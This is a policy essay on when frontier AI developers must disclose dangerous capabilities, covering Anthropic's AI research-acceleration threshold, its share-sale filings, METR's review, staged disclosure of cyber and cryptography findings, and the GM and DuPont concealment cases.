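The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR said Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. Overall, METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or to 3. So after eleven weeks inside the company, independent experts still couldn't say with confidence whether the figure was above or below two.

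METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) took this to mean that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Anthropic's policy counts the whole acceleration as long as automation plausibly explains a substantial part of it, so this lower figure doesn't put Anthropic below its threshold.

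The second document, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covered the August report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reported that most of the relevant researchers at METR and at Anthropic leaned towards thinking they hadn't. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. She thought Anthropic had crossed the threshold at least by November.

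Readers couldn't check most of this for themselves. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions, say that Anthropic had made redactions, and list the kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss. METR also said much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations.

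METR couldn't describe Anthropic's forecasts for future models, among other things. Those forecasts turned out to be the information readers most needed, because five days later Anthropic announced a determination based on what it expected from future models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepted the redactions as necessary to get a report at all, but wanted Congress to subpoena the full version.

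### Three versions of the prospectus

While METR was finishing its work, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), first filed publicly on October 26, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its research "until after it has occurred".

Anthropic filed the first amendment a week later, on November 2. It now said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and admitted that it had previously failed to notice such an acceleration until afterwards. The change was easy to miss among the financial news. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) mentioned the new safety text but led with the quarterly loss.

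In its November 9 system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest model, Anthropic wrote that it didn't think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it filed the second amendment, announcing its determination that it had met the threshold. It based this determination on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. The two statements are compatible because the first concerned a single model and the second the company's research as a whole.

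| Date (2026) | Event | Days after July 15 |
|---|---|---|
| July 15 | Cut-off date for the models in the August report | 0 |
| August 14 | Public risk report: acceleration below a factor of 2 | 30 |
| October 26 | First public S-1: might not notice an acceleration in time | 103 |
| November 2 | Amendment 1: "may imminently meet" the threshold | 110 |
| November 5 | METR: a July crossing is plausible | 113 |
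| November 9 | System card: Mythos 5.2 has not met the threshold | 117 |
| November 10 | Amendment 2: Anthropic has met the threshold | 118 |
| November 19 | Shares begin trading | 127 |

Anthropic did not give the date of its determination in the filing, identify the future models, or say how much acceleration it expected from them or when. On November 12, Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The company filed a third amendment on November 17 and updated the policy page on December 2.

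### Would a reasonable investor have cared?

Investors cared a lot about how fast Anthropic's research was going. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) described the company's core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning that AI would improve the next generation of AI, and noted that Anthropic expected to lose to its rivals if it failed to do this. Faster research was therefore mostly good news for someone thinking of buying shares, as the copper in Ontario had been.

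The exact crossing point probably mattered less to investors, because a company whose research has sped up by a factor of 1.97 should have much the same products and revenue as one at 2.03. They could have used the information that Anthropic was near two and might be above it. Suppose the company had privately estimated a 30% chance that it was above two in July, which would fit with calling it plausible while leaning against it. Under Texas Gulf, a 30% chance of something so central to the business could easily be material.

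It is harder to judge how much the withheld sentence would have added to the total mix of information. Some well-informed readers changed their minds a great deal when METR published its report. Before then, the most bullish of Lifland and colleagues had given a 50% chance that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would arrive before 2029. Afterwards, all of them thought it would probably arrive in 2027. But they were reacting to data up to October and to METR's own judgement, so a slightly franker sentence in August might have had a much smaller effect.

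Mowshowitz, by contrast, made only minor changes to his forecasts. Anthropic had already published estimates of at least 1.5 and about 1.7 in the system cards for other models, so an attentive reader could have seen the trend. Investors who didn't read system cards would have learned more from the withheld sentence.

Anthropic's policy has its own materiality test, under which outside reviewers of a risk report are asked to consider whether any redactions are material to their disagreements with the company. METR's main disagreement about the research section was that the public version understated the acceleration, and the sentence omitted from that version bears directly on this point. The omission looks material by this standard, whether or not a court would find it material to investors.

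The answer is clearer for a public-safety official, who would want to know that the time left to prepare for the weapons thresholds might be shrinking twice as fast as planned. An official could also have acted on an uncertain estimate in August, for example by asking Anthropic for its forecasts.

### Were any of the statements half-truths?

The August report is the most vulnerable to a securities claim because Anthropic told the public that the factor was less than two and left out that it might well be more. Rule 10b-5 could apply even before the listing, and after the SolarWinds ruling it could cover a report on the company's website.

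Anthropic would have a good defence. Its central estimate was below two, and it thought the true figure was probably lower still. A court might treat the sentence as a sincere opinion, although it might also find that the company left out an important fact by omitting the 1.97. Scienter would be very hard to prove, because a company trying to hide the number would hardly have given it to an outside evaluator with permission to publish its disagreement. Few people could show a loss either. Someone who sold shares privately between August and November might claim to have sold too cheaply, but buyers would probably have no complaint.

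California's attorney general would have fewer obstacles under SB 53, but the law's ban on misleading statements concerns catastrophic risk. Anthropic's main statement about that risk was that it was low, and METR agreed. The law also excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

In the October filing, Anthropic warned that it might fail to notice an acceleration in time. Anthropic later said that this had already happened. The SEC had penalised Yahoo for a similar warning about data breaches. Anthropic corrected its warning within a week. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) shows that the registration statement still hadn't taken effect on November 17. The earlier wording would therefore give people who bought shares in the offering no claim under Section 11.

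The system card of November 9 would be a half-truth if Anthropic had made its determination by then. Telling customers that the current model is below the threshold, without adding that the company expects to cross it anyway, would falsely reassure most of them. But Anthropic said in the card that it planned to publish more about acceleration soon, and the fuller statement followed a day later, so it's hard to see how the omission could have harmed anyone. The same wording would be a serious problem if the fuller statement had come three months later.

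### Four business days from when?

Suppose Anthropic had already been listed, and Form 8-K had an item for capability thresholds with the same wording as the one for cyberattacks. A filing on Tuesday, November 10 would have met the deadline of four business days if Anthropic had made its determination on or after Wednesday, November 4. If it had made the determination on November 2, when it told investors that it might imminently meet the threshold, the deadline would have been November 6 and the filing would have been late.

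An authority could also have argued that Anthropic should have decided sooner. By August 14 at the latest, the company had an indicator that implied 1.97 and thought it plausible that it had crossed the threshold. If that was enough for a determination, the filing was due on August 20, and Anthropic was 82 days late. Anthropic could reply that most of its researchers leaned toward thinking it had not crossed the threshold, and that the ban on unreasonable delay doesn't require a company to declare something it thinks is probably false.

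A fixed limit of thirty days from the finding would have avoided this argument. If the finding dated from August 14, Anthropic would have had to report by September 13 that it couldn't rule out having crossed the threshold, which was true and already written down. It would not have had to claim an actual crossing.

SB 53 probably didn't require Anthropic to announce anything by a particular date. Faster research isn't one of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident. The transparency report for Mythos 5.2 had to cover that model, which in Anthropic's view was below the threshold. If Anthropic sent California its summaries of internal risk every three months, at least one must have been due between July 15 and November 10. The state keeps these summaries confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether it mentioned the acceleration.

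Anthropic's own 30-day deadline for publishing an analysis didn't apply either, because it covers only models already in use inside the company. The November determination concerned future models and the overall pace of research, so Anthropic could say it had no such model to analyse. The policy also requires an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers a model above the research threshold, but a crossing that the company doesn't attribute to an existing model may not trigger that requirement.

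Anthropic had to publish its next regular risk report within six months of the last one, by February 14, 2027, and the report had to discuss whether the company had crossed its thresholds. If not for the share sale, Anthropic's policy would have allowed it to withhold its determination for another 96 days.

### Prompt candour or late disclosure?

There is a good case that Anthropic behaved better than the rules required. It was dealing with a trend that outside experts with excellent access could only place between 1.3 and 3. It gave METR access two days before the August report came out, showed it the private version and let METR publish its criticism. When its view changed, Anthropic revised its filing twice in 15 days. It also chose to count an expectation as a crossing, although it could have waited for more benchmark data and claimed the matter was still uncertain. A company that wanted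 to hide the crossing would be unlikely to have written a threshold it could meet so early.

The opposite view is that Anthropic told the public when its share sale had made it riskier to say nothing. For 80 days after the August report, it left its public estimate at less than two. Its first warning that a crossing might be imminent appeared in a document that investors could soon sue over if it omitted material facts. By the time of the second amendment, METR had published its findings and the acceleration was national news, covered by outlets such as Scripps News (*Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026). Anthropic then announced the determination in the risk disclosures of a long prospectus, where lawyers and investors would look for it but people who follow AI safety might not.

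The share sale probably explains when and where Anthropic made the announcement. The company was about to become liable for omissions from its registration statement, and nothing else required it to speak before February. SEC staff may have asked for the changes. They normally publish their correspondence with a company some weeks after finishing a review, so this may become public. But a legal reason to speak in November doesn't prove that Anthropic had reached its conclusion earlier.

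Whether Anthropic disclosed on time depends mainly on what it expected in August. If its forecasts then already showed the next models doubling the pace of progress, it had met its own "expect" test, and the public heard about it roughly three months late. If the forecasts first showed a doubling in early November, it told investors within days. METR saw some of the forecasts, but Anthropic's redactions prevented it from describing them. A public authority with the power to demand the August forecasts and the record of when Anthropic's leaders made their determination could probably settle the question quickly.

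The timing of the share sale was also a matter of luck. If Anthropic had gone public in the spring, filed its third-quarter report on November 5 and made the same determination on November 10, no Form 8-K item would have required it to tell investors. Its next periodic report would have been the annual one, in about March 2027, so it could have stayed silent for about four months as long as it said nothing misleading in the meantime. It actually disclosed the determination promptly, or at least before the sale, because it was not yet listed.

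## Reasons for delaying or staging disclosure

A developer that finds a dangerous capability in its model can have good reasons to delay publishing the finding. Nearly all of them are reasons to withhold it from the public or other companies. They rarely justify withholding it from an authority that can keep a report confidential, though a developer that wanted to stay silent could easily cite them for that too.

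### Misuse, theft and rivals

A full test report could teach people to do harm without the model. Suppose a model corrected novices' mistakes in handling a pathogen during a biology trial. If the developer published the mistakes and the corrections, anyone could use them, and the developer could never withdraw them.

A developer can disclose that its model makes an attack possible without explaining how to carry it out. In April, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reported that Anthropic's new model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. More than 99% of the flaws the model had found had not yet been fixed, so the post left out their technical details.

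When a developer withholds details, readers have to take much of what it says on trust. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called it "a big problem" that Anthropic wouldn't release details of its findings and just said "trust us". An authority could check the evidence on everyone's behalf, but only if it had the details. The danger of misuse justifies keeping a method from the public, perhaps permanently, but it's also a reason to tell the authority more.

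News of a powerful model may also attract thieves. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) notes that the weights of the top open models take up only about a terabyte, which would fit on a portable drive. Once other governments know that a dangerous model exists, its developer may be unable to convince them that it has deleted every copy. A hasty announcement could therefore start a scramble for the model that deleting it wouldn't stop.

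But a developer can't count on keeping a model's existence secret. On March 26, 2026, twelve days before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, *Fortune* reported that the company had left a draft announcement in a publicly searchable data store, along with nearly 3,000 other unpublished files. Some customers were already testing the model, according to *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026). The risk of theft seems a good reason to wait a few days or weeks while the developer tightens security. It's also a reason to tell a few officials early, since a government can help protect the model.

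Rivals may learn a lot just from knowing that something is possible. A company unsure whether to spend a billion dollars on a training method will be much more confident after a competitor announces that a similar method worked. Anthropic gave this reason for redacting much of METR's evidence about its research. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) accept in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that some disclosures could speed up a race. For example, if a company revealed that it had moved much of its computing power to internal use, competitors might feel forced to do the same. They suggest giving the public broad summaries and giving regulators or auditors the sensitive figures. Some facts, such as how an internal model is related to a released one, could become public after a short delay.

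This argument is weaker when rivals are about to get the same result anyway. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in widely used encryption, so neither would have gained much from hearing about the other's success. Rivals may also need a warning. Anthropic once proposed, in *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities*, that developers tell each other about significant risks and how to reduce them. Concern about rivals gives a developer no reason to delay telling an authority, unless it expects officials to pass its secrets on.

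### False alarms and penalties for candour

Early test results are often wrong, and people who hear too many false alarms stop listening. The best evidence comes from software maintainers, whom AI tools have flooded with poor bug reports. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send even its carefully checked reports more slowly, according to the company's May 2026 progress report, *Project Glasswing*.

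Anthropic's reports are mostly accurate about whether a flaw exists. By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of its models' findings and confirmed 94.2% of them, according to Anthropic's public dashboard (2026). The models' severity ratings were much less accurate. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings. A maintainer who trusted Claude's ratings would have dropped other work for many minor problems.

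An authority would have far fewer reports to read than software maintainers do. METR found twelve companies with safety frameworks. If each reported one worrying capability a month, the authority would receive 144 reports a year. Anthropic alone sent maintainers about that many every week between late May and early November. The risk of false alarms is a reason to wait until a second team has checked the result before telling the public. The developer could still tell the authority before that check, marking the report as preliminary and saying how confident it is.

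The only common argument for withholding disclosure from the authority itself is that officials may punish the company that discloses. The export-control order of June 2026 made Anthropic disable one model, Fable 5, worldwide, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags*. Other developers may conclude that Anthropic's openness about its models' hacking ability contributed to the order, whether or not it did, and that a less careful rival with an equally dangerous model could have kept selling. Charnock and colleagues concede that limiting what the public sees can't remove the risk that regulators will dislike what they learn.

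Delay is the wrong remedy for this problem, real as it is. A developer whose model is dangerous enough to restrict has no good claim to avoid the restriction by keeping quiet. If the model isn't that dangerous, the developer needs protection from a bad decision, and a well-designed disclosure duty can provide some. The law could require every frontier developer to report, so that no company was singled out for being honest. The authority could also ask the other developers to run the same test before it restricted one company's model, unless the danger was too urgent to wait.

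### How coordinated vulnerability disclosure works

The best argument for delay is that defenders need time to prepare. Software security has a well-established system for giving it to them, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. It usually works like this:

1. A researcher finds a flaw, checks that it is real and privately tells the people who maintain the software.
2. The maintainers write a fix, known as a patch, while the researcher keeps quiet.
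3. The maintainers release the patch and users install it.
4. The researcher publishes the details 90 days after finding the flaw, or about 45 days after the patch if that comes sooner.

If a researcher found a flaw on March 1 and the maintainers released a patch on March 20, the details would come out around May 4. If they never released one, the details would come out on May 30. The deadline pressures maintainers who might otherwise leave the flaw unfixed, and it eventually lets users protect themselves. It can also cause friction, as in 2015, when Google and Microsoft fell out over Google's rigid 90-day policy, according to Tech Brew.

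AI is making 90 days seem a long time to wait before disclosing a software flaw. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, the company will aim to publish flaws it reports from January 1, 2027 after 30 days if they are critical or high severity and 45 days if they are less serious, or once a patch is out if that is earlier. If attackers are already using a flaw, the target falls to seven days. The policy also allows a 14-day extension for maintainers who are making progress. After a patch, Anthropic will generally wait another 30 days before publishing full technical details.

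Anthropic probably shortened the deadlines because other people with similar tools can find the same flaws. Garrity found 18 cases in which maintainers had patched a flaw before Anthropic reported it. Patches also carry a risk, since an attacker can study one to find the flaw it fixes. Carlini and colleagues showed that Mythos Preview could turn known flaws into working attacks before most users had installed the fix.

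### A capability has no patch

Publishing the details of a software flaw does little harm once its maintainers have fixed it and users have installed the fix. A model's ability to find such flaws can't be fixed in the same way, because patching every flaw it has found so far doesn't remove its ability to find more. The developer can restrict its own model, but it can't stop another company from training one just as capable.

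For dangerous biological capabilities, the closest equivalent to a software patch might be a new vaccine or better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. These could take years, and nobody could say on a particular day that the danger was over. A rule that let developers delay disclosure until there was a fix would let them wait indefinitely, so the delay has to end on a fixed date.

Coordinated disclosure also depends on having two parties. The researcher wants to publish, the maintainer wants time, and each can hold the other to the timetable. A developer that tests its own model is both the researcher who found the problem and the company that would rather not talk about it, and nobody outside knows that the 90 days have started. An authority that received the finding at the start could take the researcher's role and insist on publication when the 90 days ended.

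### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic adapted the system to a capability in April 2026. Its engineers had given Mythos Preview and an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, the same set of flaws that Mozilla had already fixed in Firefox. Opus 4.6 produced a working attack twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic employees with no security training had also asked Mythos Preview to find a way into a program overnight and found a finished attack in the morning.

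On April 7 Anthropic announced the ability but did not make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says it gave access to companies including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could repair their systems first. Anthropic said it had been in "ongoing discussions" with US officials but did not say when they began. Some customers had the model by March 26, and outsiders can't tell whether the government heard about it before those customers did.

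Anthropic kept the details of unpatched flaws secret but published hashes for various flaws and attacks. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a document. Changing a single word of the document produces a different code, and nobody can practically reconstruct the document from the code. When Anthropic later publishes a description of a flaw, readers can therefore confirm that it hasn't changed since April.

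The interval helped some developers find and fix flaws in their software. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two Firefox versions earlier. After about a month, most of Anthropic's partners had each found hundreds of serious flaws in their own software. On June 9, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released a model of the same class to everyone, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

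Open-source projects, many of which rely on volunteers, benefited less. Coopersmith (2026) recorded in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* that Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to them by May 22, of which they had patched 97. By November 2, it had reported 5,087 and they had patched 629. The share patched doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number of unpatched flaws tripled from 1,499 to 4,458. Anthropic may have missed some patches, and maintainers may have decided that other flaws weren't worth fixing. Even so, extra time is of limited use to defenders who don't have the staff to fix the flaws.

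Some people who needed the information were outside the programme. Tech Brew reported that partners had asked for confidentiality agreements, which Anthropic later loosened so that partners could share findings more widely. Financial regulators had been pressing privately for wider sharing, according to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*. A bank supervisor who knew only that the model was good at hacking couldn't tell which banks were exposed.

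It was still right to announce the ability early and the flaws later. This order gave software companies a reason to speed up their repairs while giving attackers few details. The ability wouldn't have stayed secret for long anyway. By September 1, OpenAI had determined that its own model, Astra, met the Critical threshold for cyberattacks.

### The cryptography findings

Later in 2026, AI developers handled two sets of findings about encryption very differently. The first concerned lattices, the grid-like mathematical structures behind several new "post-quantum" standards. Cryptographers designed these standards to withstand future quantum computers, which could break much of today's encryption.

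Anthropic already had some practice with this kind of staged disclosure. In July it had published a weakness in HAWK, a candidate standard for digital signatures. Before publishing, it sent copies to government and industry and coordinated with HAWK's developers, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says* (2026). There was less to repair than there would have been if HAWK had already been adopted as a standard.

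On November 16 Anthropic gave its lattice results to several outside cryptographers, who later joined a new panel, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). It also shared them with the US government. Anthropic published the results on November 30, and the panel published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) the same day. The panel explained that using the new attack on the current standards would take far more computation than earlier attacks, which were already impractical. One member told Shao (2026), in *Days after Anthropic’s cryptography breakthrough, NSA urges national security systems to speed*, that this would need a computer "much larger than the observable universe". The panel expected the attack to improve, but advised everyone to keep moving to the new standards.

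The delay lasted only 14 days, and its purpose was to give readers who couldn't follow the mathematics the finding together with an independent explanation of what it meant.

The other findings concerned encryption that people already rely on. On December 2, three US bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA, announced that AI companies had told them about discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". They said there was no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their switch to post-quantum encryption at once. Two days earlier, the public had heard that AI had cast some doubt on the new post-quantum standards. Matishak and Martin (2026) wrote in *Feds* that it wasn't clear whether the officials meant Anthropic's lattice research.

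Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI gave the explanation in a joint statement on December 5. Both companies had found the weaknesses "in recent months" while testing unreleased models and had "promptly" told the government. The weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers and didn't affect the post-quantum standards. The companies had consulted officials closely on what to disclose and when, and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

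Withholding the methods seems justified. A presidential order in June gave federal agencies until 2035 to finish moving to the new standards, and even Anthropic and OpenAI, which are rushing, expect to need until the first half of 2027. Under the 90-day convention, the details could have come out years before most organisations were ready.

The case for delaying the warning is much weaker. The NSA says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data in the hope of reading it later, so each month of delay may have exposed more secrets. Officials could have urged a faster switch without revealing any mathematics, as they eventually did. They may have needed time to confirm the results and prepare advice, but the public can't judge whether they took too long, because "recent months" could mean that the companies made their discoveries in November or in the summer. One sentence saying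 that the warning wasn't about lattices would have prevented most of the confusion between December 2 and 5.

### The PHP leak

A disclosure delay can also end before anyone is ready. In the autumn of 2026, security researchers using OpenAI's and Google's models reported two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites. PHP's developers released emergency fixes on October 21, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026).

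Word of the flaws leaked early. Many people feared that attackers with AI tools would move faster than the fixes, and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). By October 26 attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026).

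The private period probably helped, because PHP's developers released fixes quickly. But website operators had little time to prepare, and some restricted their own services. Once attackers may have heard the news, staying quiet mainly keeps defenders uninformed. The European rule on inside information requires a company to stop delaying disclosure at that point.

An AI developer should also plan for a leak. It could write a short public statement on the day it decides to delay disclosure, naming the danger and any useful precautions, and release it within hours of a leak. The PHP case is only partly reassuring, because website owners had a fix to install within days, while people worried about a model that could help make a pathogen would have no comparable fix.

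### Conditions for a defensible delay

A developer that wants to delay disclosure should first give the authority a written reason that covers exactly what it is withholding and from whom. The danger of teaching attackers a method is a reason to withhold the method, but not to hide that a model has crossed a threshold. Putting the reason in writing also makes it harder for the developer to switch to a new excuse when the old one no longer applies.

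The delay needs a fixed end, and someone other than the developer should decide whether to extend it, as the US Attorney General does for cyberattacks on listed companies. Even a well-meaning company can miss its own deadlines. In June 2026 VulnCheck, the security company where Garrity works, found that Anthropic had left ten flaws undisclosed past its 90-day limit. If a method will stay dangerous for years, the authority could regularly review whether to keep it secret and still have the developer announce on schedule that it had crossed the threshold. Anthropic and OpenAI haven't given any date for publishing their cryptography methods or for reconsidering whether to publish them.

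A developer should report the finding to an authority before the delay begins, and the choice of authority matters. The NSA spies on other countries as well as protecting American networks, so it could benefit from a weakness that nobody repairs. Its call for a faster switch suggests that it put defence first in this case, but a developer should also report to an agency whose main job is protection, such as CISA for cyberattacks or a public health agency for biology.

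Finally, the developer has to keep a dated record of what it knew, which it can do easily with hashes. A weakness of Anthropic's public list of hashes is that the dates come from the company's own records and can be earlier than the day it calculated or listed the hash. A hash proves only that a document existed by the time an outsider received the hash. If a developer sent the authority a hash of its full test results and forecasts on the day the delay began, an investigator could later demand the documents and confirm that nobody had changed them.

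## What concealment has cost elsewhere

Companies sometimes conceal a danger even when the law requires them to report it. The government's files on General Motors (GM) and the chemical company DuPont show in detail how a duty to report can fail, though two cases can't show how often that happens. Statistical studies, mostly of data breaches and share trading, cover hundreds or thousands of events, but they seldom reveal why a company waited.

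### Duties that start with danger

Under securities law, a company has to consider what a fact means to investors. Several American safety laws instead require companies to report a hazard because it is dangerous, even if it would never affect the share price.

A carmaker has to notify NHTSA, the road safety agency, if it learns of a defect and "decides in good faith" that the defect affects safety. NHTSA's *Consent Order* with GM explains that the notice is due within five working days of that decision.

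The Toxic Substances Control Act requires a chemical company to "immediately inform" the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) once it has information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that a chemical presents a substantial risk to health or the environment. The company doesn't have to decide anything before this duty starts. In practice, "immediately" has meant about a month. When DuPont failed to report some blood tests it had received by August 5, 2004, the EPA counted the violation from September 5.

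The Consumer Product Safety Act uses nearly the same test for household products, but the deadline is 24 hours. A company that isn't sure whether it has to report can investigate first, normally for up to ten working days. Once an employee who could understand the information's significance has it, the rules generally allow no more than five days for it to reach the chief executive or whoever handles reports, which makes it harder for a company to say that its leaders never heard about it.

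| Law | What starts the duty | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicle safety law | The carmaker decides that a defect affects safety | Five working days |
| Toxic Substances Control Act | Information that reasonably supports a conclusion of substantial risk | "Immediately", in practice about a month |
| Consumer Product Safety Act | Information that reasonably supports a conclusion of serious hazard | 24 hours, after up to ten working days to investigate |

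The carmaker's deadline therefore runs from a determination, while the other two run from a finding. Either kind of duty can fail, as the GM and DuPont cases show.

### General Motors and the ignition switch

GM fitted some of its small cars with an ignition switch that turned too easily. A heavy key ring or a jolt could move the key out of the "Run" position, which cut the engine and could disable the front airbags just before a crash. According to the Justice Department's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against General Motors*, prototype tests had shown before production began in 2002 that the switch didn't meet GM's specifications, but the engineer in charge approved it anyway.

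In 2004 and 2005, customers, journalists and GM's own employees reported cars stalling. GM's engineers considered a change to the head of the key that would have cost less than a dollar a car, but rejected it. They had decided that the stalling wasn't a safety problem, and the company said so publicly in June 2005. A carmaker's duty to report a defect depends on whether it decides the defect affects safety, so GM had no deadline to meet as long as it sincerely considered the stalling a nuisance.

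By the spring of 2012, GM's investigators and some supervisors and company lawyers knew that the ignition switch could stop the airbags from working, and knew of several fatal crashes in which it might have done so. GM did not tell NHTSA until February 7, 2014, about 20 months later. In the meantime, staff kept their inquiry "offline", outside the normal recall process, until they could explain the problem and present a way of dealing with it. Dealers kept selling used cars that had the switch, with GM certifying that the ignition met all safety standards.

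The consent order bars GM from postponing a recall meeting on the grounds that it hasn't yet found a defect's exact cause or a remedy. For the same reasons, an AI developer could easily put off deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold, while its researchers worked out how the model had acquired an ability or its engineers built new safeguards. Both are useful, but an authority doesn't need the results before it hears about the danger. The order also made GM disavow some of its earlier staff training, which had weakened what internal documents said about safety, so companies were discouraging frank records long before the SolarWinds case.

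Estimates of the harm differ widely. When GM settled the criminal case in September 2015, it had acknowledged 15 deaths, according to the Justice Department. IndustryWeek's *GM Reaches Settlement After Criminal Ignition Probe* (2015) reported 124 confirmed deaths and 275 serious injuries. Many of the crashes could have happened before 2012, so neither figure measures the harm caused by the 20 months of silence. Both are better evidence of the harm caused by the initial misjudgment of the switch.

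GM paid $35 million to NHTSA, the most the law then allowed for a related series of violations. Without that limit, a fine of $7,000 for each of the 2.19 million recalled cars would have totaled about $15.3 billion. Prosecutors obtained another $900 million and appointed an independent monitor, but agreed to defer the charges and drop them if GM kept to the terms. JURIST's *GM reaches $900 million settlement of criminal charges over faulty ignition switches* (2015) reported that prosecutors charged no individual employees. The cheaper key would have cost less than $2.2 million for all the recalled cars, so GM's penalties were more than 400 times what it saved.

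### DuPont's blood tests

DuPont used the chemical PFOA to make Teflon products at a plant in West Virginia. In 1981 it tested the blood of pregnant workers and their babies and found that PFOA had passed from mother to child, but it didn't tell the EPA. By 1987 it also knew that tap water in homes near the plant contained more PFOA than the company's own guideline allowed, and it didn't report that either.

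The EPA learned of both findings on March 6, 2001, nearly 20 years after the blood tests, when the lawyer Robert Bilott sent it documents he had obtained from DuPont while suing the company over polluted drinking water. The agency had asked DuPont for all "known toxicological information" about PFOA in 1997, and the company had replied without mentioning either finding.

DuPont was prepared to argue that the blood tests only confirmed what the EPA already knew from animal studies. In a memorandum on the case, the EPA (2013) answered that it had never before had data showing that the chemical moved from mother to fetus in humans. A similar disagreement about the total mix of information would probably arise with AI. A developer that had already reported a high score on written biology questions might think a successful trial with novices added little, while officials might think the trial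 was the first evidence that mattered.

Another company had managed to follow the law, so the wording was hardly the problem. An EPA exhibit list (2016) includes a letter about related chemicals that 3M sent under the same provision on March 20, 1981. The EPA counted DuPont's violation from a date about three months later.

In 2005 DuPont agreed to pay a $10.25 million penalty and spend another $6.25 million on environmental projects, "without any admission of liability", as ENR's *DuPont to Pay $10 Million Penalty in Settlement with EPA* reported. It was the largest administrative penalty the EPA had ever obtained, but the EPA had calculated that the maximum for withholding the blood tests alone was about $184 million. The penalty comes to about $1,400 for each of the 7,204 days that DuPont withheld the tests, and it also covered seven other violations.

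The EPA settled for so little because it might have lost much more in court. A judge could have decided that the missing data hadn't directly disrupted the agency's work, which would have cut the maximum penalty for withholding the blood tests to about $6 million. The judge could also have refused to count anything more than five years before the EPA filed its complaint in July 2004. Since the agency had received the blood tests in March 2001, only about 20 months of the delay would have counted, for a maximum penalty of about $16.6 million.

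The penalty for failing to report the water data was in doubt for a different reason. In 1991 the EPA offered to let companies search their files and settle past failures to report. The terms changed so many times over the next five years that the judge said she couldn't make sense of them, and DuPont argued that those terms excused it from reporting the pollution. An amnesty might also prompt AI developers to report old findings, but the law would have to state exactly what it forgave.

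Some evidence suggests that enforcement worked. The EPA noted a significant increase in reports from industry after it filed its first complaint against DuPont in July 2004. But it gave no figures, and companies may have sent in a lot of unimportant material to protect themselves.

### Trading before the news

Concealment can also cost investors money when insiders trade on what they know. A listed company usually has four business days to report an event on Form 8-K. *The 8-K Trading Gap* (Cohen, Jackson and Mitts, 2015) studied trading during that window. In 15,419 filings from 2004 to 2014, about one in eleven of those examined, directors or officers had traded the company's shares after the event and before the public heard about it.

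The insiders' 42,820 trades beat the market by 0.42% on average. Open-market purchases, which insiders make less often, beat it by 1.63% in a few days. According to Posner, writing on a blog about public-company law, the gains grew with the length of the delay, to an average of 1.95 percentage points.

Insiders know their companies well, so they might have beaten the market in any week. To test this, Cohen and colleagues looked at announcements of new agreements with customers or suppliers. Someone who knew only that a company had signed such an agreement could have beaten the market by 0.35% by buying shares that day and selling them just before the announcement, so the information was valuable even without an insider's wider knowledge. But the study doesn't show that anyone broke the law, or that the four-day gap caused the trading, since some insiders may have delayed the filing so that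 they could trade.

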